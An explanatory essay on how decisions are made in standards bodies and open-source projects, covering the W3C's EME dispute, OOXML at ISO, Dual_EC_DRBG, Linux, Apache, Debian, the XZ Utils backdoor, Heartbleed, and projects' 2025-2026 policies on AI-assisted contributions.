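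Documents on the way to becoming standards took longer when more of the messages came from companies. Informational and Experimental documents, which the same groups write about similar technology, did not show the same delay. Firms have less to fight over in these documents because nobody has to conform to them. If commercial groups had simply taken on harder problems, both kinds of document should have taken longer, so the difference is good evidence that conflict over money caused part of the delay.

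An email address is a rough guide to someone's motives, since an engineer at a company may argue for what is technically best. The study also treats delay as a drawback without testing whether the slower standards were better. A document's label does not always show how much depends on it. The pure ML-KEM draft is Informational, yet more than a year passed between its adoption and the wider last call, and people fought over it because they expected it to influence what government buyers demand.

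### Encrypted media at the World Wide Web Consortium

In W3C's terms, resolving a formal objection means that the staff have to find a solution to which nobody objects. W3C's *Call for wide review* (2025) says that members' reviews of specifications are "technically not votes", unlike elections and appeals.

Until 2023, W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, made the final decision on objections. W3C wrote in its record of an early trial of the system that replaced this one that an objection to any decision went to the Director, even if the decision had wide support among members. The dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) was the hardest test of that arrangement.

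EME lets a web page ask a browser to play encrypted films through a separate decryption component. The specification does not describe that component, which companies such as Google keep secret. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed EME in 2012. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a W3C member, objected because American law forbids people to bypass copy protection even for some otherwise lawful purposes, such as finding security flaws. As a compromise, it suggested that members promise not to use that law against researchers and others who had done nothing else wrong. W3C did not require the promise.

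Berners-Lee overruled the objections on 6 July 2017. He had argued earlier that the browser makers would build EME with or without W3C, and that users would be better off with a common specification. The EFF appealed, and enough members supported the appeal to force a vote for the first time in W3C's history. On 18 September W3C announced that 108 members had voted to uphold the decision and 57 to reverse it, with 20 abstaining. The 108 were 58 per cent of the members who took part, and most members did not take part. W3C published EME as a Recommendation the same day, and the EFF resigned.

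Chrome and Internet Explorer had supported EME since 2013, and Netflix was already using it. Berners-Lee was probably right that a vote against EME would have withheld W3C's endorsement without removing EME from any browser. But the EFF had asked for a promise about lawsuits, which W3C's members could have made whether or not browsers supported EME.

A council can now overrule objections. It consists of W3C's Advisory Board and Technical Architecture Group, two small committees that members largely elect, and the chief executive or a delegate. According to W3C (2023), the trial councils ran while W3C was becoming an independent legal entity, which left too little time for objections. Councils have since ruled on a number of objections. W3C's list of rulings includes one that allowed a specification for digital identity documents to depend on an ISO standard.

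A council can uphold an objection, but according to W3C's template for council reports, this does not let the staff "unpublish" a document. They can only make sure that the responsible people fix the problem by the usual means. In 2025 W3C added an earlier stage to the approval of new working groups, partly to settle small problems before anyone formally objects.

### Microsoft's document format at ISO and IEC

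National standards bodies, usually one per country, vote at ISO and IEC, and each decides how to vote by its own procedure. In the ISO/IEC joint committee, a fast-track draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote, and no more than a quarter of all national votes may be negative. Abstentions do not count.

In December 2006 Ecma International, an industry association, approved Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft Office's file format, and submitted it to ISO and IEC by this route. The text was about 6,000 pages long. ISO had just published a standard for a rival format, OpenDocument, and governments were beginning to ask for standard formats when they bought software.

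The first ballot closed on 2 September 2007. Of the 32 participating bodies that voted yes or no, 17 (53 per cent) voted in favour, and 18 of all 69 national votes (26 per cent) were negative, so the draft failed on both counts. National bodies had sent in about 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates, and their delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with the comments. They had time to discuss only a small part and settled most of the rest by ballot paper without discussion.

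National bodies then had thirty days to change their votes. By the end of March, 24 of the 32 participating bodies (75 per cent) were in favour, and 10 of 71 votes (14 per cent) were negative. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, mainly over how the meeting was run. The management boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals in August, and the two organisations published the standard in November 2008.

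The most serious complaints concerned the national votes. More than twenty firms, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it voted. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, an offer Microsoft called a mistake. The Swedish institute annulled its vote because one firm had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. Norway's institute voted in favour although most of its technical committee was opposed, and thirteen committee members later resigned.

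The organisers of an international ballot can check each country's vote but not how the country arrived at it. An IETF chair may discount the same message repeated by twenty newcomers, as Salowey did. The Swedish institute could not discount votes in this way until it found that a firm had voted twice.

Nobody had to show working code that followed the approved text. The vote gave Microsoft what it needed for government contracts, but its own programs did not write the stricter of the standard's two versions until Office 2013. Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting, complained publicly about the delay in 2010.

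### Dual_EC_DRBG and the National Institute of Standards and Technology

NIST normally publishes a draft, invites comments and then decides. It also has to consult the NSA on cryptography. In June 2006 it published a set of approved methods for generating the random numbers that programs need for making secret keys. One of them was Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted.

The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Points on such a curve can be multiplied by whole numbers. Going forwards from *s* to *sQ* is easy, but working back from *sQ* to *s* is practically impossible. Each round has two steps:

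1. The generator computes *sP* and takes the point's first coordinate as the new *s*.
2. It computes *sQ* with the new *s*, drops the first 16 bits of that point's first coordinate and outputs the rest.

Suppose whoever chose the points kept a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. After seeing one output, this person tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits to find the candidates for *sQ*, then uses the next output to identify the right one. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and the first coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number. From then on, this person can predict everything the generator produces, including the keys.

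Cryptographers raised doubts before NIST published the standard. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the output was measurably less random than it should be. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door at a conference. They did not claim that the NSA had kept *d*, and nobody outside the agency could have proved it. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, publicized the warning in *Wired* that November and advised people not to use the generator.

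NIST kept the generator for six more years. Many experts thought the matter unimportant because they assumed that nobody would choose a generator so much slower than the alternatives. But the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used library in 2004, two years before NIST approved it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA 10 million dollars under a contract to do so, and had then used this early adoption to argue for NIST's approval. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. If the report is right, the generator's use in working code was treated as evidence for a standard that should have been rejected.

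In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had worked to weaken a standard that matched this one. Within days NIST advised against using the generator and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the generator from the final text in June 2015, almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. Critics had been able to comment throughout, but NIST did not have to convince them. Salz (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, gives the excuse that NIST had to follow the NSA's recommendations at the time. A panel that reviewed the affair for NIST in 2014 concluded instead that the agency had to consult the NSA but could reject its advice, and that it needed more cryptographers of its own to do so.

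ISO and IEC, where national bodies vote on standards, had done no better when they included the same generator in a 2005 standard. Their delegates were more suspicious later, and in 2018 they rejected Simon and Speck, two ciphers that the NSA had designed.

NIST ran an open competition for post-quantum cryptography, as it had for ordinary encryption in the 1990s. From 2016 it invited anyone to submit a method, required a reference implementation with each, and published them all for others to attack. From the 69 methods in the first round, it chose Kyber in 2022 and published it as ML-KEM in 2024. NIST's cryptographers still make the final decision. In November 2024 NIST put its plan for retiring the old methods out for comment, and its own editorial review board approved the final version on 21 October 2026, according to *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner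 and colleagues, 2026).

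## Who decides in an open-source project?

Open-source projects let anyone submit a patch and leave the choice to their maintainers, much as NIST lets anyone submit an encryption method and leaves the choice to its staff. About 2,000 people contribute to the Linux kernel in a year, but only one of them can merge changes into the main copy. Unlike entrants in NIST's competitions, they all have a licence to copy the code and develop it separately, so the people who decide have to keep enough contributors and users willing to stay.

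Open-source projects set their own rules for who decides, and some never write them down. Kesan and Shah found that a group votes on decisions at Apache and a single leader makes them at Linux, and both arrangements have survived.

### Linux

Linus Torvalds started the Linux kernel in 1991 and is still the only person who can merge patches into its main copy, according to the kernel documentation's *How the development process works*. He selects very few patches himself. In version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he picked 112 of more than 9,500, and subsystem maintainers chose the rest. Each maintainer looks after one part of the kernel, such as networking or memory management, collects patches for it in a separate repository and asks Torvalds to pull them into his. Maintainers may in turn pull patches from people who look after smaller parts. Torvalds sometimes reads what the maintainers send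 closely, but he usually trusts them. Developers call this arrangement a chain of trust.

A contributor with a ten-line fix for the kernel posts it to the mailing list for the relevant subsystem, where anyone may comment. The contributor must then persuade that subsystem's maintainer, who probably has another job too. If nobody objects and nothing happens, the documentation advises the contributor to keep sending the patch.

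A new version of the Linux kernel comes out every two or three months. Torvalds accepts new features for about two weeks, a period called the merge window. He then publishes a release candidate roughly once a week for six to ten weeks and in principle takes only fixes. The main test of readiness is the list of regressions, which are things that worked in an earlier version but no longer do. Most versions are released with a few known regressions, because a delay would let more new work accumulate and break more things in the next version. Microsoft's managers accepted known bugs in Windows for a similar reason, though they also had a launch date to meet. After the release, a separate team under Greg Kroah-Hartman issues corrections, using only fixes that are already in the main copy.

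Torvalds can also remove code. In June 2025, well after the merge window had closed, Kent Overstreet sent him a new feature for bcachefs, a file system Overstreet had written. Overstreet argued that users needed it to recover their data. Torvalds merged it but told him that they would probably part ways in the next cycle. He took no further changes from Overstreet, and that autumn he removed bcachefs from the kernel. Overstreet now distributes it separately, so users have to install it themselves.

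Torvalds was not elected, and until recently the Linux project had no written procedure for replacing him. *Linux kernel project continuity*, part of the kernel documentation, now covers the case in which he cannot or will not continue. According to It's FOSS's *What Happens to Linux After Linus Torvalds?*, either the organiser of the latest Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of leading developers, or the chair of the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board has 72 hours to start a discussion among the people invited to that summit. The successor would thus come from a group largely formed through Torvalds's own chain of trust.

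### Apache

Each Apache project has a management committee that votes on releases and invites new members from among the contributors. A release needs yes votes from at least three committee members, and more yes votes than no votes. Anybody on the mailing list may vote, but only the committee's votes are binding. The vote normally stays open for at least 72 hours. Before voting yes, members must download the package to their own machines, check its signature, build it and test it.

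No one can veto a release, but a single committee member can veto a change to the code by giving a technical reason, and the change stays out until that member withdraws the objection. One bad change can be removed without harming the rest of the program, whereas a release may contain a year's work by dozens of people, and a veto would let any member with a grievance block all of it. A member who thinks a change is dangerous should therefore object before the release, when a single objection can still keep it out.

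The release manager can call off a vote when somebody finds a serious fault, and usually does, but cannot publish an official version without the three required votes.

### Python

Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, had the last word on every change to it until July 2018. His title was "benevolent dictator for life". He resigned after an exhausting argument over a small piece of new syntax, which he had accepted despite much opposition, and he left no instructions for replacing him. The core developers, who have the right to merge changes, drafted several competing plans for governing the project and voted on them that December.

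Python's core developers chose to have a five-member steering council, which they elect after each yearly release. No more than two members may work for the same employer, so that no company dominates the language or appears to. The council can accept or reject any proposal, though under its constitution it should use that power as little as possible. The core developers can remove the council by a two-thirds vote.

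A release manager, who is one of the core developers, decides whether a particular version is ready. Thomas Wouters managed Python 3.13, which was due on 1 October 2024. In September, developers found that a new method of reclaiming unused memory made some programs much slower. They removed it, gave testers an extra release candidate on 1 October, and released the final version six days later. At a firm like OANDA, executives might have made the choice between keeping a feature and meeting a release date.

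### Debian

Debian is a distribution, a complete operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of programs, most of them written by other people. Its constitution gives each member, called a Debian Developer, authority over the packages they maintain. The release team decides when to stop accepting new versions, which packages are fit to include and when to release the distribution. It works from a list of "release-critical" bugs and can drop a package that has one. The team gets its authority from the project leader, whom the developers elect every year.

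When Debian developers disagree on a technical matter, the project's technical committee, which has at most eight members, can settle it. The committee needs a three-to-one majority to overrule a developer about their own package. In 2014, it had to choose the program that starts everything else on a Debian machine. It split four to four between two candidates, and the chairman's casting vote decided for systemd.

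The general resolution, a vote of all the developers, is above them all. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists past votes, including some on matters as small as the project's logo. Developers once used it to avoid a long delay to a release. In April 2004 they approved what the ballot called editorial amendments to the Social Contract, Debian's set of promises to its users. The release manager, Anthony Towns, read the new wording to mean that documentation and other data, as well as programs, had to be under free licences. The next version could not meet that standard for a long time, and Towns had no power to ignore the new text. The developers who approved it had apparently not considered how it would affect the timetable. That summer the developers voted to postpone the amendments until the version was released, which happened a year later.

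### Chromium

Google publishes most of the code of its Chrome browser as an open-source project called Chromium, which Microsoft Edge, Brave and several other browsers also use. Chromium's rules are fairly open. Every part of the code has listed owners, and a change needs the approval of one of them. An outsider who has contributed ten to twenty substantial patches and found three supporters can get permission to merge changes. But by Google's own count, the company made about 94 per cent of the changes in 2024. Its employees also run the release schedule and decide which late fixes get into a version.

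Google replaced Chrome's rules for browser extensions with Manifest V3, which removed the method that the strongest ad blockers used to stop unwanted traffic. Google cited security, privacy and speed, while critics pointed out that it earns most of its money from advertising. Google raised some of the limits in response to complaints but kept the main change, and by mid-2025 Chrome no longer ran the old extensions. Brave, a browser built on the same source code, promised to support a few of them for as long as it could. To do so, it must maintain code that Google is removing, and the work grows with each new version.

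In January 2025 Google, Meta, Microsoft and Opera set up a fund at the Linux Foundation to pay for work on Chromium. The fund left Chromium's governance unchanged, so Google still decides what is released, even when its rivals pay for the work.

### Written rules and daily practice

Constitutions like these set out who may decide, but others may decide in practice. *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023) compares formal rules with practice in the Apache Incubator, where new projects learn the foundation's methods before it accepts or retires them. To graduate, a project must have made at least two releases that comply with the Apache licence, and the people with the right to merge code must come from at least three organisations.

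The researchers collected the public mailing lists of 208 projects. They used software to find messages about governance, such as votes, committees and licences, and sorted them by topic. For each topic they measured how much governing the projects did and how closely their descriptions of it resembled the foundation's written policies. They then compared both measures with the number of rules on that topic.

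Projects did not spend most of their effort on the topics with the most rules, but where there were many rules, developers' accounts of what they did resembled those rules more closely. Neither the effort nor the resemblance was closely related to whether a project graduated. This is evidence that people follow the rules when a matter comes up and otherwise think about something else. It is weaker evidence that the rules are useless, because all the projects worked under the same policies and the study could not compare them with projects that had none. Resemblance is also an indirect measure, since a developer can repeat the foundation's wording and ignore its meaning, and decisions made in private conversations do not appear on a public list.

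The Apache Software Foundation has no rule on some important questions. In 2017 the developers of NetBeans, a program for writing software, discussed on their mailing list whether to review each change before or after merging it. Apache lets its projects choose, but it is strict about releases, for which it offers legal protection.

Oliveira and colleagues studied governance files from more kinds of project, but the files show only what the projects wrote down. Of the 54 files, 30 came from projects under the Apache licence, though the researchers had sampled eight licences equally. Companies and foundations like that licence, which may explain why it was overrepresented. All but one of the files described how the project makes decisions, and 49 covered technical procedures, a category that includes releases.

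For each role in a file, the researchers recorded its scope, its powers and duties, and how people gained or lost it. They left a blank where the file gave no information. Finding out whether people in these roles use their powers would take the kind of evidence that Chakraborti and colleagues gathered.

### What a fork costs

Someone who loses an argument in any of these projects can start a fork, and no committee can forbid it. Apache began as something close to a fork of the university's abandoned web server. But a fork starts without the original's name, website or most of its users, and its maintainers have to fix every security hole from then on.

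Some opponents of the technical committee's decision on systemd left Debian in 2014 to make a version without it, called Devuan. They published their first stable release in May 2017, two years after the Debian release it was based on. Devuan still exists, but most Debian users stayed with Debian.

Valkey, which comes from Redis, did much better. Redis is a very fast database that many websites use to keep frequently needed data in memory. In March 2024 the company that owned the Redis name put future versions under licences that restricted cloud providers from selling the software as a service. The old licence allowed this, but it also allowed anyone else to continue from the last version under the old terms. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced that Valkey would do so, with backing from Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. The first stable release followed in April.

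Valkey could move this quickly because people who knew the code joined it. Two of the five members of Redis's core team, who worked for Amazon and Alibaba, became leaders of Valkey. Their employers sold the software as a service and could afford to pay for its upkeep. Several Linux distributions then replaced Redis with Valkey, which brought in users who didn't have to make the choice themselves. In May 2025 Redis offered an open-source licence again. Its chief executive conceded that the earlier licence change had damaged relations with the community, but said it had achieved its aim because the cloud companies now maintained their own version.

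The right to fork restrained Redis only after the damage was done, and it might not have restrained the company at all if several rich firms had not opposed it. Volunteers with the same licence and the same complaint would have had the same legal right, but they would have had to maintain a database in their spare time.

### How XZ Utils changed hands

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools included in nearly every Linux distribution. For years Lasse Collin maintained it alone. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. The following spring, other unknown accounts said on the mailing list that the project was too slow and that Collin should hand it to somebody with more time. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

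By early 2023 Tan could merge changes directly, and in March Tan published a release. Later Tan gained control of the project's web page. In February and March 2024 Tan published two versions with a hidden back door, which would have let its owner into many machines over the internet. Other accounts urged distributions to adopt these versions quickly. Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, was investigating why logins on his test machine took half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was. Most people who have studied the messages think the impatient strangers belonged to the same operation.

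Collin followed common practice by giving authority to someone who had done good work for a long time. People rise the same way in Linux's chain of trust and at Apache. Long service is normally good evidence of honesty, because few people would work for two years to sabotage a compression library, but an attacker willing to do so looks exactly like a good recruit. Unlike the larger projects, XZ Utils had nobody to watch the new maintainer afterwards, because Collin, the only other maintainer, was exhausted and had been glad of the help.

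The power to release packages mattered separately from the power to merge changes. The packages Tan published contained material missing from the public repository, so even a careful reader of every merged change would not have seen all of it. Apache's rules would have required at least two other people to build and test the package. I would not count on them to find a back door designed to survive testing, but Tan would have had to win over or deceive more than one tired volunteer. Debian's slow releases also helped, because the bad versions had reached only the editions for developers and testers, not the stable edition that most servers run.

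### Contributions from machines

All these arrangements rely on a patch taking more effort to write than to send. That stopped being true once language models could write plausible code on request, and in 2025 and 2026 projects had to decide how to respond.

Some projects refuse AI-generated code. Gentoo, another Linux distribution, banned it in April 2024 by a vote of its elected council. Prakash (2026) reports in *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* that GCC, a widely used set of compilers, and OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java that Oracle leads, have also banned it. According to wording quoted by a reader on Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, GCC's ban applies to "legally significant" contributions, and only "for the time being". The usual worry is that a model may reproduce somebody else's code, which the project would then publish under a licence the owner never gave. Posch (2026)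 writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted such contributions, but gives no count.

Debian held a vote on AI-assisted contributions, open to Debian Developers from 15 to 28 August 2026. Matthias Geiger proposed amending the Social Contract to forbid any contribution made with a language model, and the ballot included seven other proposals. Linuxiac's *Debian Opens Vote on the Future of AI-Assisted Contributions* describes them all. Geiger's ban would have covered Debian's own packaging, documentation and discussions, but not the programs Debian takes from others, so its users would still have received AI-written code in the Linux kernel.

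Voters ranked the options, and the count compared every pair. Debian (2026) tallied 425 votes. The project's rules set the quorum at one and a half times the square root of the number of developers, which implies about 1,045 of them, so roughly two in five took part. "Responsible Use of Generative AI" beat every other option:

| Rival option | What it meant | Ranked the winner higher | Ranked the rival higher |
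|---|---|---|---|
| Ban via the Social Contract | No contributions made with language models | 287 | 115 |
| Allow with conditions | Contributors must disclose major AI help | 203 | 148 |
| Reject as far as practical | Only people may write messages and bug reports; breaches fall under the Code of Conduct | 272 | 127 |
| Accept for Debian-specific work | Review everything and label it when needed | 232 | 115 |
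| A cautious approach | Discourage AI without banning it | 210 | 130 |
| Debian is created by humans | Use AI for research, but submit none of its output | 251 | 139 |
| Avoid on climate grounds | Ask contributors not to use it where possible | 244 | 154 |
| None of the above | No resolution | 281 | 126 |

The ban needed three votes for every one that preferred "none of the above". It got 144 against 257, so it would also have failed under simple majority rule. The closest contest was over disclosure. The runner-up would have required contributors to declare significant help from AI, but the winning text only encourages them to.

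The resolution neither endorses nor prohibits the tools. Contributors must understand, review and test whatever they submit, and they answer for its quality and legal status. They may not give outside AI services confidential material, such as unpublished security flaws, without clear permission. Anyone planning large-scale automated changes should discuss them first. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* that this adds no new check. It relies on human review, which people are most likely to skimp on when code arrives faster. The developers also declined to say whether a model's output can infringe copyright, so each of them now has to judge that individually.

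Antoine Le Gonidec, who had formally seconded the ban, left Debian over the result of the vote. The winning proposal's author regretted the loss of contributors, thought it too early for a final decision and wanted to return to the subject in about two years. Hertzog (2026) wrote in *Debian’s General Resolution on AI and LLM* that he would make language models vanish if he could, but he weighed his vote against the danger of splitting Debian and putting off newcomers. He was glad the ballot was secret because he had friends on every side.

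Linux adopted its policy on AI-assisted code without a vote. Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), and the first version arrived with Linux 7.0 the next spring. Every kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the sender has the right to contribute it. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI tool may not add that line. A person must review the code, sign for it and take full responsibility.

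The policy also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag with the name of the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* removed the name, saying that it gave proprietary companies "free advertising". Others doubted the tag itself. On the Linux kernel mailing list, one developer argued that nobody can prove a patch came from a model, so the rule punishes only those who admit it. Another replied that contributors who hide their use of a model lose the maintainers' trust, on which the whole system depends.

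Both had a point, but the figures supported the first. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of the 18,533 changes in the release candidates of Linux 7.3 carried the tag, and that developers believed the real share of AI-assisted changes was much higher. In October Levin himself proposed dropping the tag. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, answered that clear expectations are worth having even if some people ignore them. Torvalds then rejected "stupid rules" against particular tools and said that what matters is whether developers understand their work. The documentation no longer includes the requirement.

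Kernel developers now also use models to review patches. In August Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, announced that there was money to review patches with Meta's models, with several models reading each patch to catch anything the others made up. Torvalds has credited AI-written fixes with most of the progress in a recent kernel version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. The models only advise the maintainers, who still decide what to merge. Linux is therefore more cautious than Meta, where RADAR can merge a change that nobody has read.

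Bad bug reports may have taken up more of maintainers' time than bad patches. Under the kernel's rules, an AI tool that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, write a fix and test it, but leave any submission to a person. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on reports that turn out to be wrong.

Daniel Stenberg had the same trouble as leader of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. The project paid rewards for reports of security flaws. By 2025 he was receiving long, confident reports of flaws that did not exist, and in a talk he estimated that these made up between 30 and 70 per cent of submissions. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could come back the next day under a new name. Public shaming helped a little.

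In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. The rewards had given people "too strong incentives" to invent problems, according to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Anyone may still report a flaw without payment. The reports then improved as AI models did, and Stenberg describes the result from about March as "high quality chaos" on his blog. A false report takes an hour to dismiss, but a true one needs a fix, a new release and a public warning, and curl has the same few people to do this work.

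## What happens when code passes from one institution to another?

Curl's maintainers decide when a new version is ready, and the firms that build curl into phones and cars then decide whether to ship it. Much of the world's code passes through several institutions in this way, but a bug can get past the checks at all of them. The Heartbleed bug, which became public in April 2014, was in a feature that a doctoral student designed and the IETF made a standard. An open-source project merged the student's code after one review, and firms shipped it. The bug stayed in released software for just over two years.

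### A thesis and a standard

TLS normally runs on top of TCP, which delivers data in order and detects failed connections. DTLS is a version of TLS for connections that may lose messages, such as those used for internet calls. When a computer using DTLS receives nothing, it cannot easily tell whether the other computer has gone or simply has nothing to send. Robin Seggelmann worked on this problem for a doctorate while employed at Münster University of Applied Sciences in Germany. In *SCTP*, Seggelmann (2012) proposed a heartbeat, a short message whose content the other computer has to send straight back.

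The thesis acknowledges that a heartbeat needs no content to do this job. But Seggelmann allowed content of any length, "to make the extension as versatile as possible", and senders could use it to match each reply to its request. Because the length could vary, every message had to state it, and the bug was in how the code handled that number. Seggelmann added heartbeats to OpenSSL, the open-source library that many web servers use for TLS, and timed how quickly a connection recovered when a laptop or phone changed networks. These tests showed that heartbeats worked when both computers followed the rules.

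When Seggelmann defended the thesis in October 2012, the university's examiners could have failed it but could not have stopped the heartbeat code, which OpenSSL had released seven months earlier. Seggelmann could by then cite both that release and the IETF's standard as results. Examiners judge ideas and measurements, and they had little reason to read code that two outside bodies had accepted. A university licensing office would not have tested it either.

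At the IETF, the TLS working group, its area director and the steering group (IESG) could each have refused the heartbeat extension. Sarolahti (2011), in *tsv-dir review of draft-ietf-tls-dtls-heartbeat-01*, checked the rules on timing and congestion, and asked whether TCP's own way of checking a connection would be enough. The IESG then invited comments from the whole IETF until 18 October 2011. A day later the security reviewer, Gondrom (2011), in *secdir review of draft-ietf-tls-dtls-heartbeat-03*, agreed with the draft that it raised no new security considerations. Barnes (2011), in *Telechat Review of draft-ietf-tls-dtls-heartbeat*, asked only for changes of wording.

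Sarolahti's question mattered most in the end. The answer was a sentence saying that heartbeats could check a connection much more often than TCP does, and the group kept the extension for TLS as well as DTLS. Websites use TLS over TCP, so most of them would probably have escaped if the group had limited heartbeats to DTLS.

The security reviewer was right about the text, which contained the rule that would have prevented the bug. The finished standard, *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), requires the receiver to discard any message whose stated length is too large. A January 2011 draft with the same title (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2011) already had a version of the rule, nearly a year before OpenSSL merged the code. Neither text includes a warning to programmers that an attacker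 might lie about the length.

### The missing check

A heartbeat message consists of one byte for its type, two bytes for the length of its content, the content itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. If the content is "hello", the length field is 5 and the message has at least 1 + 2 + 5 + 16 = 24 bytes. OpenSSL's code read the length field, copied that many bytes from the start of the content, and sent the copy back. It never compared the length field with the size of the message that had arrived.

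An attacker could therefore send the same 24 bytes but state a length of 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. The reply would contain the 5 bytes of "hello", the 16 bytes of padding and the next 65,514 bytes of the server's memory. Those might include another customer's password or the private key the server uses to prove its identity. The attacker could repeat the request as often as necessary.

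The fix, Henson's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, makes the program discard a message if 1 + 2 + the stated length + 16 is more than the size of the message. The program accepts the honest message, whose sum and size are both 24, and discards the attacker's, whose sum is 65,554. A comment beside the new line cites the section of the IETF's standard that required this check. Adam Langley, one of the two programmers who prepared the fix, is among the people thanked in the standard for their comments.

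### One review on New Year's Eve

Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, merged Seggelmann's code an hour before midnight GMT on 31 December 2011. The merge record, *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats* (Henson, 2011), lists one reviewer, "steve", who was Henson himself. He was the only person along the route whose job then was to review the code and reject it if necessary. According to The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), perhaps only Seggelmann and Henson studied the code before others put it into their products.

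Henson did not publicly explain what he had looked for. Seggelmann had already sent OpenSSL useful fixes and was writing the standard, so a busy reviewer might reasonably have assumed that the code followed it. Some people suspected a planted back door, as they later did with XZ Utils. Seggelmann called the flaw a simple programming error that the reviewer had also missed (Grubb, *Man who introduced serious 'Heartbleed' security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately*). On 27 February 2012, Henson merged Seggelmann's corrections to how heartbeats handled padding (Henson, 2012, *Fix padding bugs in Heartbeat support*), but the length check was still missing when OpenSSL 1.0.1 came out on 14 March.

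Debian, Ubuntu, FreeBSD and other distributions shipped the new version, as did Google in one version of Android and Cisco in 16 products. Any of them could have stayed with an older OpenSSL or rebuilt the library with a special option that left heartbeats out. They presumably checked that their own products worked with the library and assumed that OpenSSL's developers had checked the library itself. Windows was safe only because Microsoft used its own TLS code.

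Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24 to 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. They also found the bug in 74 kinds of device and software package, from printers and security cameras to a till system for pizza shops. They found no sign of attacks in traffic recorded at four sites before the announcement, which makes large-scale earlier abuse less likely but does not rule it out.

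### Who heard first, and what changed

Neel Mehta of Google found the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL on 21 March 2014, and Google repaired its own servers the same day. It told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April, by which time some of the library's largest users were already protected. The next day Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the bug independently. OpenSSL released its fix on 7 April. Debian and Red Hat had less than a day's warning, while Ubuntu and Cisco learned of the bug when everybody else did.

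Each website then had to install the fix. The 500 most popular sites all did so within 48 hours, but about 3 per cent of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. Operators also needed new keys, in case the old ones had been stolen. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10 per cent replaced their certificates (the files used to verify a site's key) within a month, and 14 per cent of those kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless. Durumeric and colleagues notified some of the operators who had not installed the fix before notifying others, and in the meantime the first group was 47 per cent more likely to install it.

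The reforms mostly provided money and staff. OpenSSL had been receiving about 2,000 dollars a year in donations. Within weeks the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for full-time work on OpenSSL. About a dozen firms, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each promised the initiative 100,000 dollars a year for three years. Some developers preferred to fork the code. The OpenBSD project started LibreSSL, and Google started BoringSSL.

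OpenSSL's developers also began having different people review and merge each change, and they re-examined the heartbeat feature. In June 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck asked on their mailing list whether anyone used heartbeats, and suggested that they existed because somebody had needed a thesis topic. Dettman (2015), a developer of another cryptographic library, replied in *Patch fixing some heartbeat issues (vs latest git master)* that none of that library's users had ever asked for them. Tuexen (2015), who had co-written the standard, answered in the same thread that TCP's own checks were too slow. The standard's authors had told Sarolahti much the same four years earlier.

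For OpenSSL 1.1.0, Salz's *Remove TLS heartbeat, disable DTLS heartbeat* removed heartbeats from TLS and turned them off by default in DTLS. Richard Levitte reviewed the change beforehand. *Remove heartbeat support*, which removed the rest, had two reviewers, so removing the feature got more scrutiny than adding it had.

### Cookies, a standard that browsers ignored

The IETF and the makers of OpenSSL agreed about heartbeats, but browser makers largely ignored the IETF's objections to cookies. Lou Montulli invented cookies at Netscape in 1994 so that online shops could remember a customer from one page to the next. Netscape put them into its first browser without waiting for a standard, and first used them to count returning visitors to its own website. Shah and Kesan point out that early versions of the browser neither documented cookies nor let users control them.

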